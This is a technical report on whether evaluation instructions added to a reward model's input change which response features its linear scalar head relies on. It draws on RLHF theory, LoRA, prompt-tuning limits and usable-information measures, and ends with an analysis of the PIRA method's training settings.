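# Do evaluation instructions change what a reward model's scalar head reads?

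## How a reward model turns text into a score, and what the question asks

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a prompt and a response a single number, higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use it to train chatbots through reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot generates responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This requires scores for far more responses than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgments. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

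*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a well-known version of this process. Contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. The rankings were noisy, with contractors agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on one group's rankings predicted that group's preferences with about 72% accuracy and other contractors' preferences with about 70%.

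Some recent work adds an evaluation instruction to the text that the reward model scores. The instruction asks for a judgement of the response and often names a criterion. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) reports better accuracy from fewer labelled comparisons with this method. Because of how the reward model computes its score, we need separate evidence to show that the instruction makes the model rely on different properties of the response, such as correctness rather than length.

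### From text to a number

Most of a reward model is its backbone, a pretrained language model. The backbone splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of internal activations at each one. Most backbones work from left to right, so only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole prompt and response. That vector is the representation, h. It has 1,024 entries in the 400-million-parameter Ettin models that Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained as safety classifiers in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026).

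The scalar head is a second, much smaller part. It holds one learned weight for each entry of h, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant:

r = w·h + b

Here r is the reward, w is the weight vector, also called the head direction, and b is the constant bias. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes this as the default design. It is still in use. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts a linear head on the last token of two Qwen3 models to score how well responses fit a culture's norms.

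For example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", response A is "Canberra." and response B is "Sydney, which is the country's largest city." Suppose also that h has only two entries, one tracking correctness and one tracking length, with A at (1, 0.4) and B at (0, 0.8). A head with weights (1, 0.5) and no bias gives A a score of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and B a score of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Correctness and length are features, which are properties of the text that one can read from the representation. In a real backbone, a feature seldom has its own entry. It is closer to a direction in the vector space, and the head direction overlaps a little with many feature directions at once.

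The head's output is meaningful only at the token where training applied the loss. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, ran a trained head over every token of one response. It got values such as −4.87 and −7.04 at earlier tokens, then 0.65 at the end-of-text token, the only meaningful value. The position of this token matters when placing an instruction. A prefix comes before the text and can influence the computation at every later token, while a suffix sits between the response and the token where the score is read.

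Some reward models have a head with an extra layer and a nonlinear function. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found that a single linear layer performed worst of the heads it tried. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found that extra depth in the head helped slightly on two benchmarks and hurt on a third. The question of what a head reads is clearest for linear heads, because a nonlinear head has no single direction to inspect.

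### How training sets the head

Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model gives a probability of about 0.69 that A is preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice, so it is about 0.37 if the labeller chose A (−ln 0.69) and about 1.17 if the labeller chose B (−ln 0.31). Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It is cruder than the loss because it ignores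 the size of the difference.

Only the difference matters, so the bias cancels:

r_A − r_B = w·(h_A − h_B)

InstructGPT's developers used this freedom after training to set the bias so that the contractors' example responses scored zero on average. Under the same equation, when the label favours A, the update to w points along h_A − h_B, and its size is proportional to the probability the model assigned to B. A property that is the same in both representations affects neither the ranking nor the update.

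The head usually starts from random weights. *The N+ Implementation Details* draws them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of h. If h has 1,024 entries, a typical weight is about 0.03 in size. Before training, such a head should order pairs no better than chance. Everything it learns to read in h comes from the labelled comparisons. Xue's case for evaluation instructions starts from the point that, with a plain input, the model has to learn from those comparisons both that its task is scoring and how to score.

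How much of the model changes besides the head depends on the training method. Freezing the backbone and training only the head takes the least compute. Each text then has a fixed representation, and training only chooses a direction. Researchers also use this setup as a measuring tool, called a linear probe. Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, updates every weight in the backbone, so the representation changes along with the head.

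Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between them. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a small learned correction, W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a scaling constant and A and B are thin matrices. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about a million numbers, while a rank-16 correction has 32,768, about 3% as many. B starts at zero, so the pretrained model is unchanged when training begins. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

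Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends partly on which layers it covers. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the two learn equally well on small and medium datasets if LoRA covers all the layers. LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Those experiments trained models to write text or solve problems, not to score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) did train a reward model with LoRA, at rank 256, and cites earlier findings as grounds for expecting the result to be representative of full fine-tuning. Two reward models trained with LoRA can therefore differ a good deal in how much training could change their representations.

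That freedom has a drawback when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues compared a frozen backbone under a small nonlinear head with a backbone adapted by LoRA. Each cell gives pairwise accuracy for the frozen version, then the adapted one. Of the three test sets, only the first comes from the same source as the training data.

| Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
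| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

On familiar data, training on fifty times as many comparisons improved the frozen version by less than two points and the adapted version by six. The pretrained representation of a plain input apparently contained a limited amount of information that this head could use. *Less is Enough* (2026) likewise reports larger gains in reward modelling from LoRA than from training the head alone.

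Yang and colleagues also argue that the random head damages pretrained features. The correction that reaches the representation during training is a multiple of w, so while w is still random, the early updates push the backbone in an arbitrary direction. Their evidence is the row for 8,000 comparisons, where the adapted version does worse on unfamiliar data from HHH-Alignment. The two versions are level on MT-Bench, so the argument rests on one test set.

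### The same text with an instruction, and the generative judge

Written plainly, the input for response A is just the question and the answer:

> What is the capital of Australia? Canberra.

With an evaluation instruction as a prefix, here the opening sentence of one of the ten that Xue used, it becomes:

> Evaluate whether the response demonstrates a reliable grasp of facts and reasoning. What is the capital of Australia? Canberra.

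The backbone processes the longer input and produces a vector h′ at the last token, which may differ from h. The head then computes w·h′ + b as before, and the reward model still produces no text.

The idea comes from generative judges, language models that deliver their verdicts in words and are normally given such instructions. In the well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, the model has to act as an impartial judge of two responses, weigh helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, disregard length, explain itself briefly and finish with a letter for the winner. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, separates judges that write a critique from judges whose score is a token probability. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes judges that do both, writing an explanation first and then using the log-probability of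 the verdict letter as the reward. The written explanation is much of the appeal of generative judges. Scalar reward models take little compute to run, but, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, they don't explain why one response beats another.

Like a scalar head, the judge uses a linear readout of the representation h. A language model's output layer has one row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's raw score is the dot product of its row with h. If u_A and u_B are the rows for the letters A and B, the judge's log odds of A versus B are (u_A − u_B)·h. Pretraining has already fixed the direction u_A − u_B, but it is connected to response quality only when an instruction makes a verdict the natural next token. The judge therefore needs an instruction, while a scalar head can work without one because its direction is learned from labelled comparisons.

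Alderete and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, one that answers through the pretrained output layer and one with a new, randomly initialized head. Using about 29,000 examples, they found little difference in accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that the new head is the main obstacle once labels are plentiful. However, safety classification is not preference scoring, and 29,000 examples may be enough to overcome a handicap that shows at 500.

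### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Evaluation instructions help reward models" can mean several things.

- The accuracy claim: a reward model trained with an evaluation instruction reaches higher pairwise accuracy than one trained without it.
- The representation claim: an instruction changes the representation in such a way that a fixed head ranks responses differently.
- The feature claim: a head trained with an instruction relies on different features from a head trained without one.

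The accuracy claim can be true while the feature claim is false. An instruction might help the backbone compute correctness more reliably, so that a head that already relied on correctness makes fewer mistakes. It might also give training a better starting point, in which case the plain version would reach the same result with more data. Part of the gain may come from averaging the scores from several instructions, as Xue does, which reduces noise whatever the wording.

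Accuracy can also stay the same when the head relies on different features. In the Canberra example, a head with weights (0, −2) ignores correctness and penalises length. It scores A at −0.8 and B at −1.6, so the difference is still 0.8, and the preference probability and loss are unchanged. None of these three quantities can distinguish a head that mostly rewards correctness from one that only rewards brevity on this pair. Telling them apart would require a pair in which the correct answer is longer. Preference datasets contain many features that are correlated in this way, so a benchmark average is weak evidence about what a head reads.

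Something similar happens in trained networks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Alderete and colleagues describe classification experiments from that paper in which LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy but added new directions to the weights, nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones. This finding is about weights inside the backbone, not the features that a head relies on, so it supports the feature claim only by analogy.

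The representation claim is easier to establish, since testing it takes only one trained head and two instructions. But establishing it does not settle the feature claim, because a head trained with an instruction that shifts the representation can adjust to the shift and still rely on the same features as before.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The report starts with theory because the equation for score differences already limits what a fixed instruction can do to a linear readout. Training runs that differ only in whether they include an instruction test the accuracy claim directly but barely test the feature claim. With linear probes on frozen models, the backbone cannot adapt, so any change in accuracy must come from the representation or from how the probe was fitted. Text embeddings, which are vectors used to compare documents, are a related case because some embedding models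 take an instruction along with the text, and researchers can measure how the vectors change. Changing the instruction given to a trained reward model tests the representation claim.

Examining the head weights comes closest to testing the feature claim. Most tools for inspecting language models assume an output layer with a row for every token, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) rebuilds them for a head with a single row. Comparing two heads still takes care. If one was trained on instructed inputs and the other on plain ones, and each backbone changed during training, the same entry of w can represent different things in the two models. A small angle between the two head directions would then not show that the heads rely on the same features.

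## What a fixed instruction can and cannot do to a linear readout

A reward model ranks two responses by the difference between their scores, w·(h_A − h_B). An evaluation instruction can therefore change the ranking only by changing h_A − h_B, the difference between the two representations. Many of the changes an instruction might make to the representations do not affect this difference.

In the simplest case, the instruction adds the same vector c to every representation:

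(h_A + c) − (h_B + c) = h_A − h_B

The constant cancels in the score difference, as the head's bias does. In the Canberra example, with head weights (1, 0.5), adding c = (3, −1) to both representations raises the scores from 1.2 and 0.4 to 3.7 and 2.9, and the difference is still 0.8. The constant also cancels during training if the backbone is frozen, so a head trained on shifted representations ends up with the same weights as one trained on plain ones from the same start. The shift can vary with the user's question and still cancel, because both responses in a pair answer the same question.

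People often say a prompt puts a model into a certain mode. If "evaluation mode" is one constant direction added to every representation, a researcher could detect it easily, but it would shift every response's score by the same amount and leave the differences between scores unchanged. There is a small exception in most current backbones, which rescale the last vector to a standard size before the head reads it. A constant added before the rescaling changes the size of some vectors more than others, so some of its effect remains in the score differences.

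An instruction has a real framing effect only if the way it changes the representation depends on the response. If it moves the representations of responses A and B by δ_A and δ_B, the score difference changes by w·(δ_A − δ_B), where w is the head's weight vector, so the two movements must differ along w. Suppose w = (1, 0.5) and the instruction doubles the first entry, which represents correctness. Response A moves from (1, 0.4) to (2, 0.4), response B stays at (0, 0.8), and the score difference grows from 0.8 to 1.8.

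Even an interaction may leave the set of possible rankings unchanged. Suppose the instruction applies the same affine map, h′ = Mh + c, to every representation. A head trained on plain input may then rank responses differently, which is enough for the representation claim. But if M is invertible, a new head can undo the map, so the same rankings are possible with or without the instruction. The instruction then affects only how easily training finds each ranking.

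### How a prefix and a suffix reach the score

Tokens influence one another through attention. In each attention layer of a causal model, a token receives a weighted average of vectors computed only from itself and earlier tokens. The weights are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well the receiving token's query vector matches the key vector of each token in the average.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives a formula in which each prefix token adds a term to attention's weighted average at every later position. Putting an instruction to check facts before the word "Canberra" could therefore change how the backbone processes that word, starting at the first layer.

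A suffix comes too late for that. The vectors at the question and response tokens are the same, at every layer, as they would be without it. Only the suffix tokens and the final token, where the head reads the score, can change. They can still do further work on what the backbone has already computed, but they have to start from an encoding of the response that the instruction did not influence. (One practical consequence is that a developer can process a response once and try ten suffixes on it, whereas ten prefixes take ten full passes.)

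*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that, in text generation, trained vectors worked better when placed before the input than between the input and the output, as one would expect if changing the encoding of the input matters. Those vectors were optimised rather than written as English sentences, so linear probes with prefixed and suffixed instructions give a more direct measurement.

### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

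Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out exactly what a prefix does to a single attention layer. Take a prefix of one token, and let α be the share of attention that a later token gives to it. The weights on all the other tokens must then shrink to make room, and they all shrink by the same factor, 1 − α. If the last token gave "Canberra" three times the weight of "Australia" before, it still does. The output of the layer changes from t to

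t′ = αμ + (1 − α)t

where μ is a vector that depends on the prefix and not on the response. A longer prefix replaces μ with a mixture of several such vectors. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mixture hardly varied with the input.

If a scalar head reads this layer directly and α is the same for both responses, αμ cancels and the score difference is multiplied by 1 − α, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the last token attends more to the prefix after one response than after the other. In a first layer, the last token has the same query in both cases, and α is e / (e + Z), where e measures how well the prefix matches the query and Z sums the matches of all the other tokens. A longer response adds terms to Z, so α tends to be smaller. One layer can therefore make the instruction's effect depend on the response, but this effect is at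 least as likely to vary with the response's length as with its quality.

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical effect of this restriction by training small transformers on sorting. A one-layer model that had learned to sort digits in ascending order reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning, but 0% with a trained prefix, because the new task requires attending to the large digits first. But when a model was pretrained on four tasks at once (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two), a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. The backbone apparently worked on all four tasks in parallel, and the constant shift from the prefix was enough for the next part of the network to pick one.

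That next part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear network that the model applies at each token. Because it is nonlinear, a constant shift in its input need not produce a constant shift in its output. Once a prefix has shifted the vectors at the response tokens, the next attention layer can also give some of those tokens more weight than before. In this way, an instruction about facts could plausibly direct attention to the words that state them. The prefix cannot change the learned rule for matching one token against another, which full fine-tuning can rewrite.

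In a 40-layer model pretrained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% on a new task that combined two of them, sorting and then adding one, but only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA correction reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%. These prefixes were trained vectors, which can do anything ordinary text can and more, so their limits also apply to written instructions. If the limits carry over to large models, an instruction can bring out a backbone's existing ability to judge correctness but cannot add a missing one. Petrov and colleagues leave open how well their toy results describe large pretrained models. They also point out that the one-layer result does not cover a written suffix, whose deeper representations depend on the response before it.

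The effect of an instruction can also be described exactly as a change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that context placed before a token has the same effect on a transformer block as a rank-1 change to the weights of its MLP, plus a vector shift if the block has skip connections. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and to later blocks. An instruction therefore resembles a very small LoRA correction that differs from token to token. This equivalence does not limit how useful the change can be.

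Other theorems show that prompts can do much more, but they allow the transformer's weights to be specially constructed. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right prompt. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a later proof needs only a single attention head. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes that training is not guaranteed to find such weights, or come close to them. For a given single layer, Wang and colleagues also construct datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise.

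Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts much shorter than the task seldom help a transformer that could not already do it. Prompts much longer than the task tend to make the transformer give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. The theorems are about generated answers, but the second has an analogue in a reward model, where the last token is always the same. If an instruction dominated the representation in this way, the head could read nothing about a response except its length.

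### No new information, but information that is easier to read

An instruction that is the same for every response contains no information about any of them, and in Shannon's information theory, processing cannot add any. The representation is a function of the instruction and the text, so it has at most as much mutual information with the label as the text itself, which makes an evaluation instruction useless by this measure.

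The measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and a scalar head is a very limited one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes the reader into account. Choose a family V of allowed predictors. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. For a reward model with a frozen backbone, V is the set of scalar heads. Guessing at random between two responses costs ln 2, or 0.693, so the usable information is 0.693 minus the lowest Bradley–Terry loss that any head can reach.

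Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with a label as the plain text but is almost useless to an ordinary language-processing model until it is decrypted. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) makes the same point about learned representations, which cannot contain more Shannon information about the label than the raw text but can contain more usable information for a given model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which a representation contains plenty of information but in a form too nonlinear to use.

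Correctness is a good candidate for information of this kind because it depends on the question and the answer together. Suppose the representation of a plain input were the sum of a vector for the question and a vector for the response. The question vector would cancel in the difference between two responses' scores, so the head would rank "Canberra" and "Wellington" in the same order whether the user asked for the capital of Australia or New Zealand. The representation would contain everything needed to judge the answer, but no linear head could use it, however many comparisons it trained on. If an instruction led the backbone to compute whether the answer matches the question, it would make correctness usable by a linear head, which more training data for the head could not do. Real backbones surely compute some of this match without an instruction, so the open question is how much an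 instruction adds.

The instruction should add less when training updates the backbone as well as the head. V then includes many more functions, possibly including some that process a plain input as if it contained the instruction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single examples as the log-probability of the correct label under a model trained with the input, minus its log-probability under a model trained without the input. For a score difference of 0.8, as in the Canberra pair, this is about 0.32. If an instruction raised the difference to 1.8, it would be about 0.54. Averages over chosen kinds of pairs, such as those where the better answer is shorter, could help test the feature claim. The same method can isolate one property of the text. In a hate speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information about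 the label that the language model BERT could use. A similar test on preference data could measure how much information about the preferred answer a head can get from length alone.

### An example with quality and length

An example with two features shows the difference between information that is present and information that is easy to use. In every pair, one response is better and one, possibly the same one, is longer. The labeller's choice agrees with quality in 90% of pairs and with length in 70%, and the two agreements are independent. If each feature is scored +1 when it favours the preferred response and −1 when it favours the other, the average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for quality and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for length.

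With a plain input, the backbone encodes quality at a scale of 0.2 and length at a scale of 1. In this example, the head is the average labelled difference, preferred response minus rejected response. The first training step from zero weights moves in this direction, and a heavily regularised head, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, ends up pointing roughly the same way. Before scaling, the differences average 0.8 in quality and 0.4 in length, so the head is (0.2 × 0.8, 0.4) = (0.16, 0.4). It scores a short, good response 0.37 below a long, poor one (0.16 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.37). An instruction that raises quality to a scale of 1 gives the head (0.8, 0.4), which scores the short, good response 0.4 above the long, poor one.

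| | Plain input | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Head set to the average difference | (0.16, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Short, good response minus long, poor one | −0.37 | +0.40 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Head after ample data, no regularisation | (11.0, 0.85) | (2.2, 0.85) |
| Short, good response minus long, poor one | +1.35 | +1.35 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The lower half of the table gives the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss when data are unlimited. The plain head puts a weight of 11 on quality to make up for the faint encoding, so the two heads score every pair identically. They rely on the same features to the same degree even though their weights are very different, so judging the feature claim by the weights alone would give the wrong answer.

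With an unrestricted linear head, usable information is about 0.40 for both inputs. If the weight vector's length is limited to 1, it is about 0.13 for the plain input and 0.30 for the instructed one, and accuracy stays at 70% and 90% respectively, however much data there is. More comparisons close the gap only if the weight vector can grow longer, and that growth is slow. For a feature at a scale of 0.2, gradient descent initially changes the score by only 0.2², or one twenty-fifth, as much as it would at a scale of 1. Weight decay and early stopping can both keep a head in the top half of the table.

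Noise would make the gap last longer. A weight of 11 also multiplies any random variation along the quality direction, so if the plain encoding is noisy as well as faint, rescaling cannot recover the full signal. The example leaves out noise. Determining which case real reward models resemble requires measured learning curves.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the model can extract it. It reports that networks sometimes rely on an available feature over a more predictive one. This bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and depth increased it. The hope is that an evaluation instruction makes quality more available in this sense.

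### Why a prompt might make a label easier to read

The example assumes that the instruction strengthens quality. Two theories of pretrained language models give reasons to expect a similar effect, but a reward model only partly meets their assumptions.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) describes using next-word prediction to classify film reviews by sentiment. One could compare the probabilities a language model gives to happy and sad words after a review, but most of the probability would go to words such as "The", which start a new sentence and reveal little about sentiment. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review moves probability to words such as "good" and "boring".

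They call a task natural if a linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities can solve it with a small loss τ and no weight larger than B. They then prove that, for a language model whose prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, the classification loss is at most

τ + B√(2ε/γ)

where γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the texts in the task. A good prompt lowers B. Roughly speaking, if the telling words share 1% of the probability, the classifier needs weights of around 100 to separate the classes. If they share half, weights of around 2 will do, and the second term falls by a factor of 50. This is the faint quality feature again, with large weights as the price of reading it. The prompt could also lower γ, since a review followed by exactly those words is rarer than the review alone, and that would take back some of the gain.

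The bound applies to a classifier on next-word probabilities, but a scalar head takes the representation h as input. Saunshi and colleagues connect the two with an assumption about the distribution of word vectors in the output layer, which makes certain averages of those vectors a linear function of h. This relation held only loosely in GPT-2, where the linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared size of those averages unexplained on three datasets. They also trained linear classifiers on frozen GPT-2 without and with a prompt at the end of the text. Each cell gives accuracy without the prompt, then with it.

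| Task | Representation h | Averaged word vectors | Probabilities of 30 or fewer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 87.5 / 89.4 | 83.3 / 87.3 | 82.6 / 85.4 |
| Sentiment, 5 classes | 49.2 / 49.4 | 43.5 / 48.6 | 44.0 / 47.6 |
| News topic, 4 classes | 90.7 / 91.1 | 84.6 / 88.2 | 83.8 / 86.1 |

The prompt helped everywhere, but least in the column that corresponds to a scalar head, where the gain was 1.9 points on one task and under half a point on the other two. Most of what the prompt brought out in the next-word probabilities was apparently already readable from h.

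*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) makes stronger assumptions about text and gets a sharper result. It assumes that a chain of hidden states generates the words, that the label is a linear function of the probabilities of the hidden states given the text, and that the language model predicts missing words perfectly. A linear head on those predictions can then recover the label if each hidden state has its own pattern of word probabilities, one that no mixture of the other patterns can reproduce. This condition cannot hold when there are more hidden states than words in the vocabulary. With three states and two words, for example, the prediction contains only one free number, which is not enough to determine the probabilities of three states.

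Adding a trained prompt vector relaxes the condition so that it has to hold only for the states that matter to the label. This works because the prompt enters by multiplication. Let q be the list of state probabilities given the text, and p a list that the prompt determines. The prediction depends on the products p₁q₁, p₂q₂ and so on. If p is zero for the irrelevant states, they drop out, and the head can separate the rest. This kind of interaction remains in the difference between two scores, whereas an added constant would cancel.

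In simulations with a vocabulary of ten symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states, the trained prompt improved accuracy at every size, especially above ten hidden states. Wei and colleagues also analyse a version in which a persistent memory stores aspects of meaning, such as the subject, place and mood of a sentence. In that version, the prompt can restrict the memory to the values relevant to the label.

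Of these theories, this one comes closest to supporting the feature claim, since a head without the prompt has to read a mixture of relevant and irrelevant states. The proof shows that a suitable prompt vector exists, and training finds it together with the head, using labels. It doesn't imply that an English instruction to a reward model, such as "Evaluate whether the response demonstrates a reliable grasp of facts", comes close to that vector. The multiplication is also exact only because the hidden-state model assumes it. The one-layer result above suggests that a prefix in a transformer mostly adds and rescales, so any selective multiplication has to come from deeper layers. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a prompt as evidence that a pretrained predictor conditions on, and concludes that some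 limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

### When training also changes the backbone

Most reward models do not keep the backbone frozen. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ask when fine-tuning changes a model so little that a simpler method can describe the process. This method represents each input by its gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The dot product of two inputs' gradients measures how similar the inputs are, and a function that computes such similarities is called a kernel. If the gradients barely change during training, fine-tuning amounts to predicting each new label from similar training examples, using similarities that the pretrained model has already fixed.

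A prompt changes the gradients before training starts, and so changes which examples count as similar. For a scalar head on a frozen backbone, the gradient of a score difference with respect to w is h_A − h_B. Two comparisons are similar if their difference vectors point the same way. A constant shift added to both h_A and h_B also cancels here.

Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with a prompt behaves like a kernel method in very wide networks if the pretrained model, given the prompt, can already solve the task. Intuitively, a model that is nearly right needs only small changes. A randomly initialised head doesn't meet this condition, because its first outputs are arbitrary however good the backbone is. Their prompted models avoid the problem by using the pretrained output layer to predict words such as "great" and "terrible".

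Experiments tested the theory on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, using 16 or 64 examples per class. With prompts, the kernel solved 12 of the tasks about as well as fine-tuning, and 8 of those 12 also met the other criteria for kernel behaviour. Six of the tasks included a comparison with standard fine-tuning, which uses a new head and no prompt. Without a prompt, the kernel fell as much as 16 points short of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. More data improved the kernel without a prompt, but the prompted kernel stayed ahead. The prompt's wording also mattered. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was only a colon, the kernel reached 56% with 16 examples per class, while fine-tuning reached 80%.

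These results fit a generative judge better than a scalar reward model. The prompted setup changes both the input text and the head, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the text contributes by itself. A reward model with an evaluation instruction and a new scalar head shares only the text change, and the theorem does not apply to it. Starting the head from a trained linear probe does not seem enough to restore kernel behaviour, since Malladi and colleagues did that in their standard setup and still found the large gap.

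## Reward models trained with and without an evaluation instruction

The most direct way to test the accuracy claim is to train two reward models on the same comparisons and add an evaluation instruction to the input of only one. Xue ran this test in a paper published in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Xue's method, PIRA, combines the instruction with two kinds of averaging, and only some of the experiments separate the effects of the three.

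### How PIRA works

PIRA has ten instructions, each two or three sentences long, which a language model drafted and people refined. Their subjects include facts and reasoning, relevance to the user's request, logical consistency, usefulness to a general reader, clarity and style, and the risks of using the response in practice. Some call for output that a scalar reward model cannot produce, such as a short paragraph on each weakness.

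For each training comparison, PIRA draws one instruction at random and uses it as the prefix for both responses. The label is the same whichever instruction comes up, so a pair in which people preferred the clearer but less accurate response can appear under the instruction to check facts. Training therefore gives the model no reason to apply a different criterion under each instruction. If anything, it teaches the model to rank responses the same way under all ten. (By contrast, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) fine-tunes a reward model specifically to take stated context into account.)

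To score a response, PIRA averages its scores under six instructions. With a linear head, the average is

(1/6) Σ (w·h′ₖ + b) = w·h̄′ + b

where h′ₖ is the representation under instruction k and h̄′ is the mean of the six. Averaging is therefore equivalent to reading one smoother representation along the same head direction. It reduces variation that differs between instructions and keeps whatever they have in common.

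The other kind of averaging uses dropout, which sets a random share of a network's activations to zero. PIRA runs the head twelve times on each representation, with dropout rates between 10% and 40%, and averages the scores. If the head is a single linear layer and dropout acts on its input, this should bring almost no benefit, because dropout normally rescales the remaining activations so that the expected score equals the score from a single pass without dropout. Averaging could help a head that has a hidden layer. Xue calls the head lightweight but does not give its depth.

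Xue tested PIRA on four backbones (LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and six preference datasets. HH contains conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, and HH-cleaned is a version with cleaner labels. SHP contains Reddit replies, Oasst conversations written by volunteers, UltraFeedback responses that an AI model rated, and Alpaca-farm responses to general instructions. Xue trained for two passes through the data and averaged the results over three random seeds.

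### How much the backbone could change

The training settings determine whether PIRA tests reward models in general or something closer to a linear probe. Xue trained the head at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the backbone at 1 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times lower. Xue also updated the backbone only through rank-128 LoRA on the query and value layers of attention.

With 500 comparisons, a batch size of 32 and two passes, training takes 32 steps. AdamW, the optimiser, moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, so by a rough estimate a head weight can move by about 0.016 in total. That is the typical size of a random starting weight when h has 4,096 entries, as in LLaMA3-8B. An entry of the LoRA matrix B, which starts at zero, can reach only about 0.00003. With the usual starting values for A, that changes the query and value vectors by well under 1%. In a run this small, the backbone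 is practically frozen, and the head can use only the pretrained features that the input activates.

Entries of B can grow larger in longer runs. Training on 100,000 comparisons takes about 6,250 steps, and an entry could reach 0.006, which is enough to matter if successive updates mostly have the same sign. Xue does not report how many comparisons the main results used, so it is unclear how much those backbones changed.

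A nearly frozen backbone could make the plain baseline weak. Yang and colleagues found that fifty times as much data hardly helped a head on a frozen backbone, and Xue's plain models may have been limited in the same way. An instruction would then look more useful than it would if compared with a plain model whose backbone could adapt freely.

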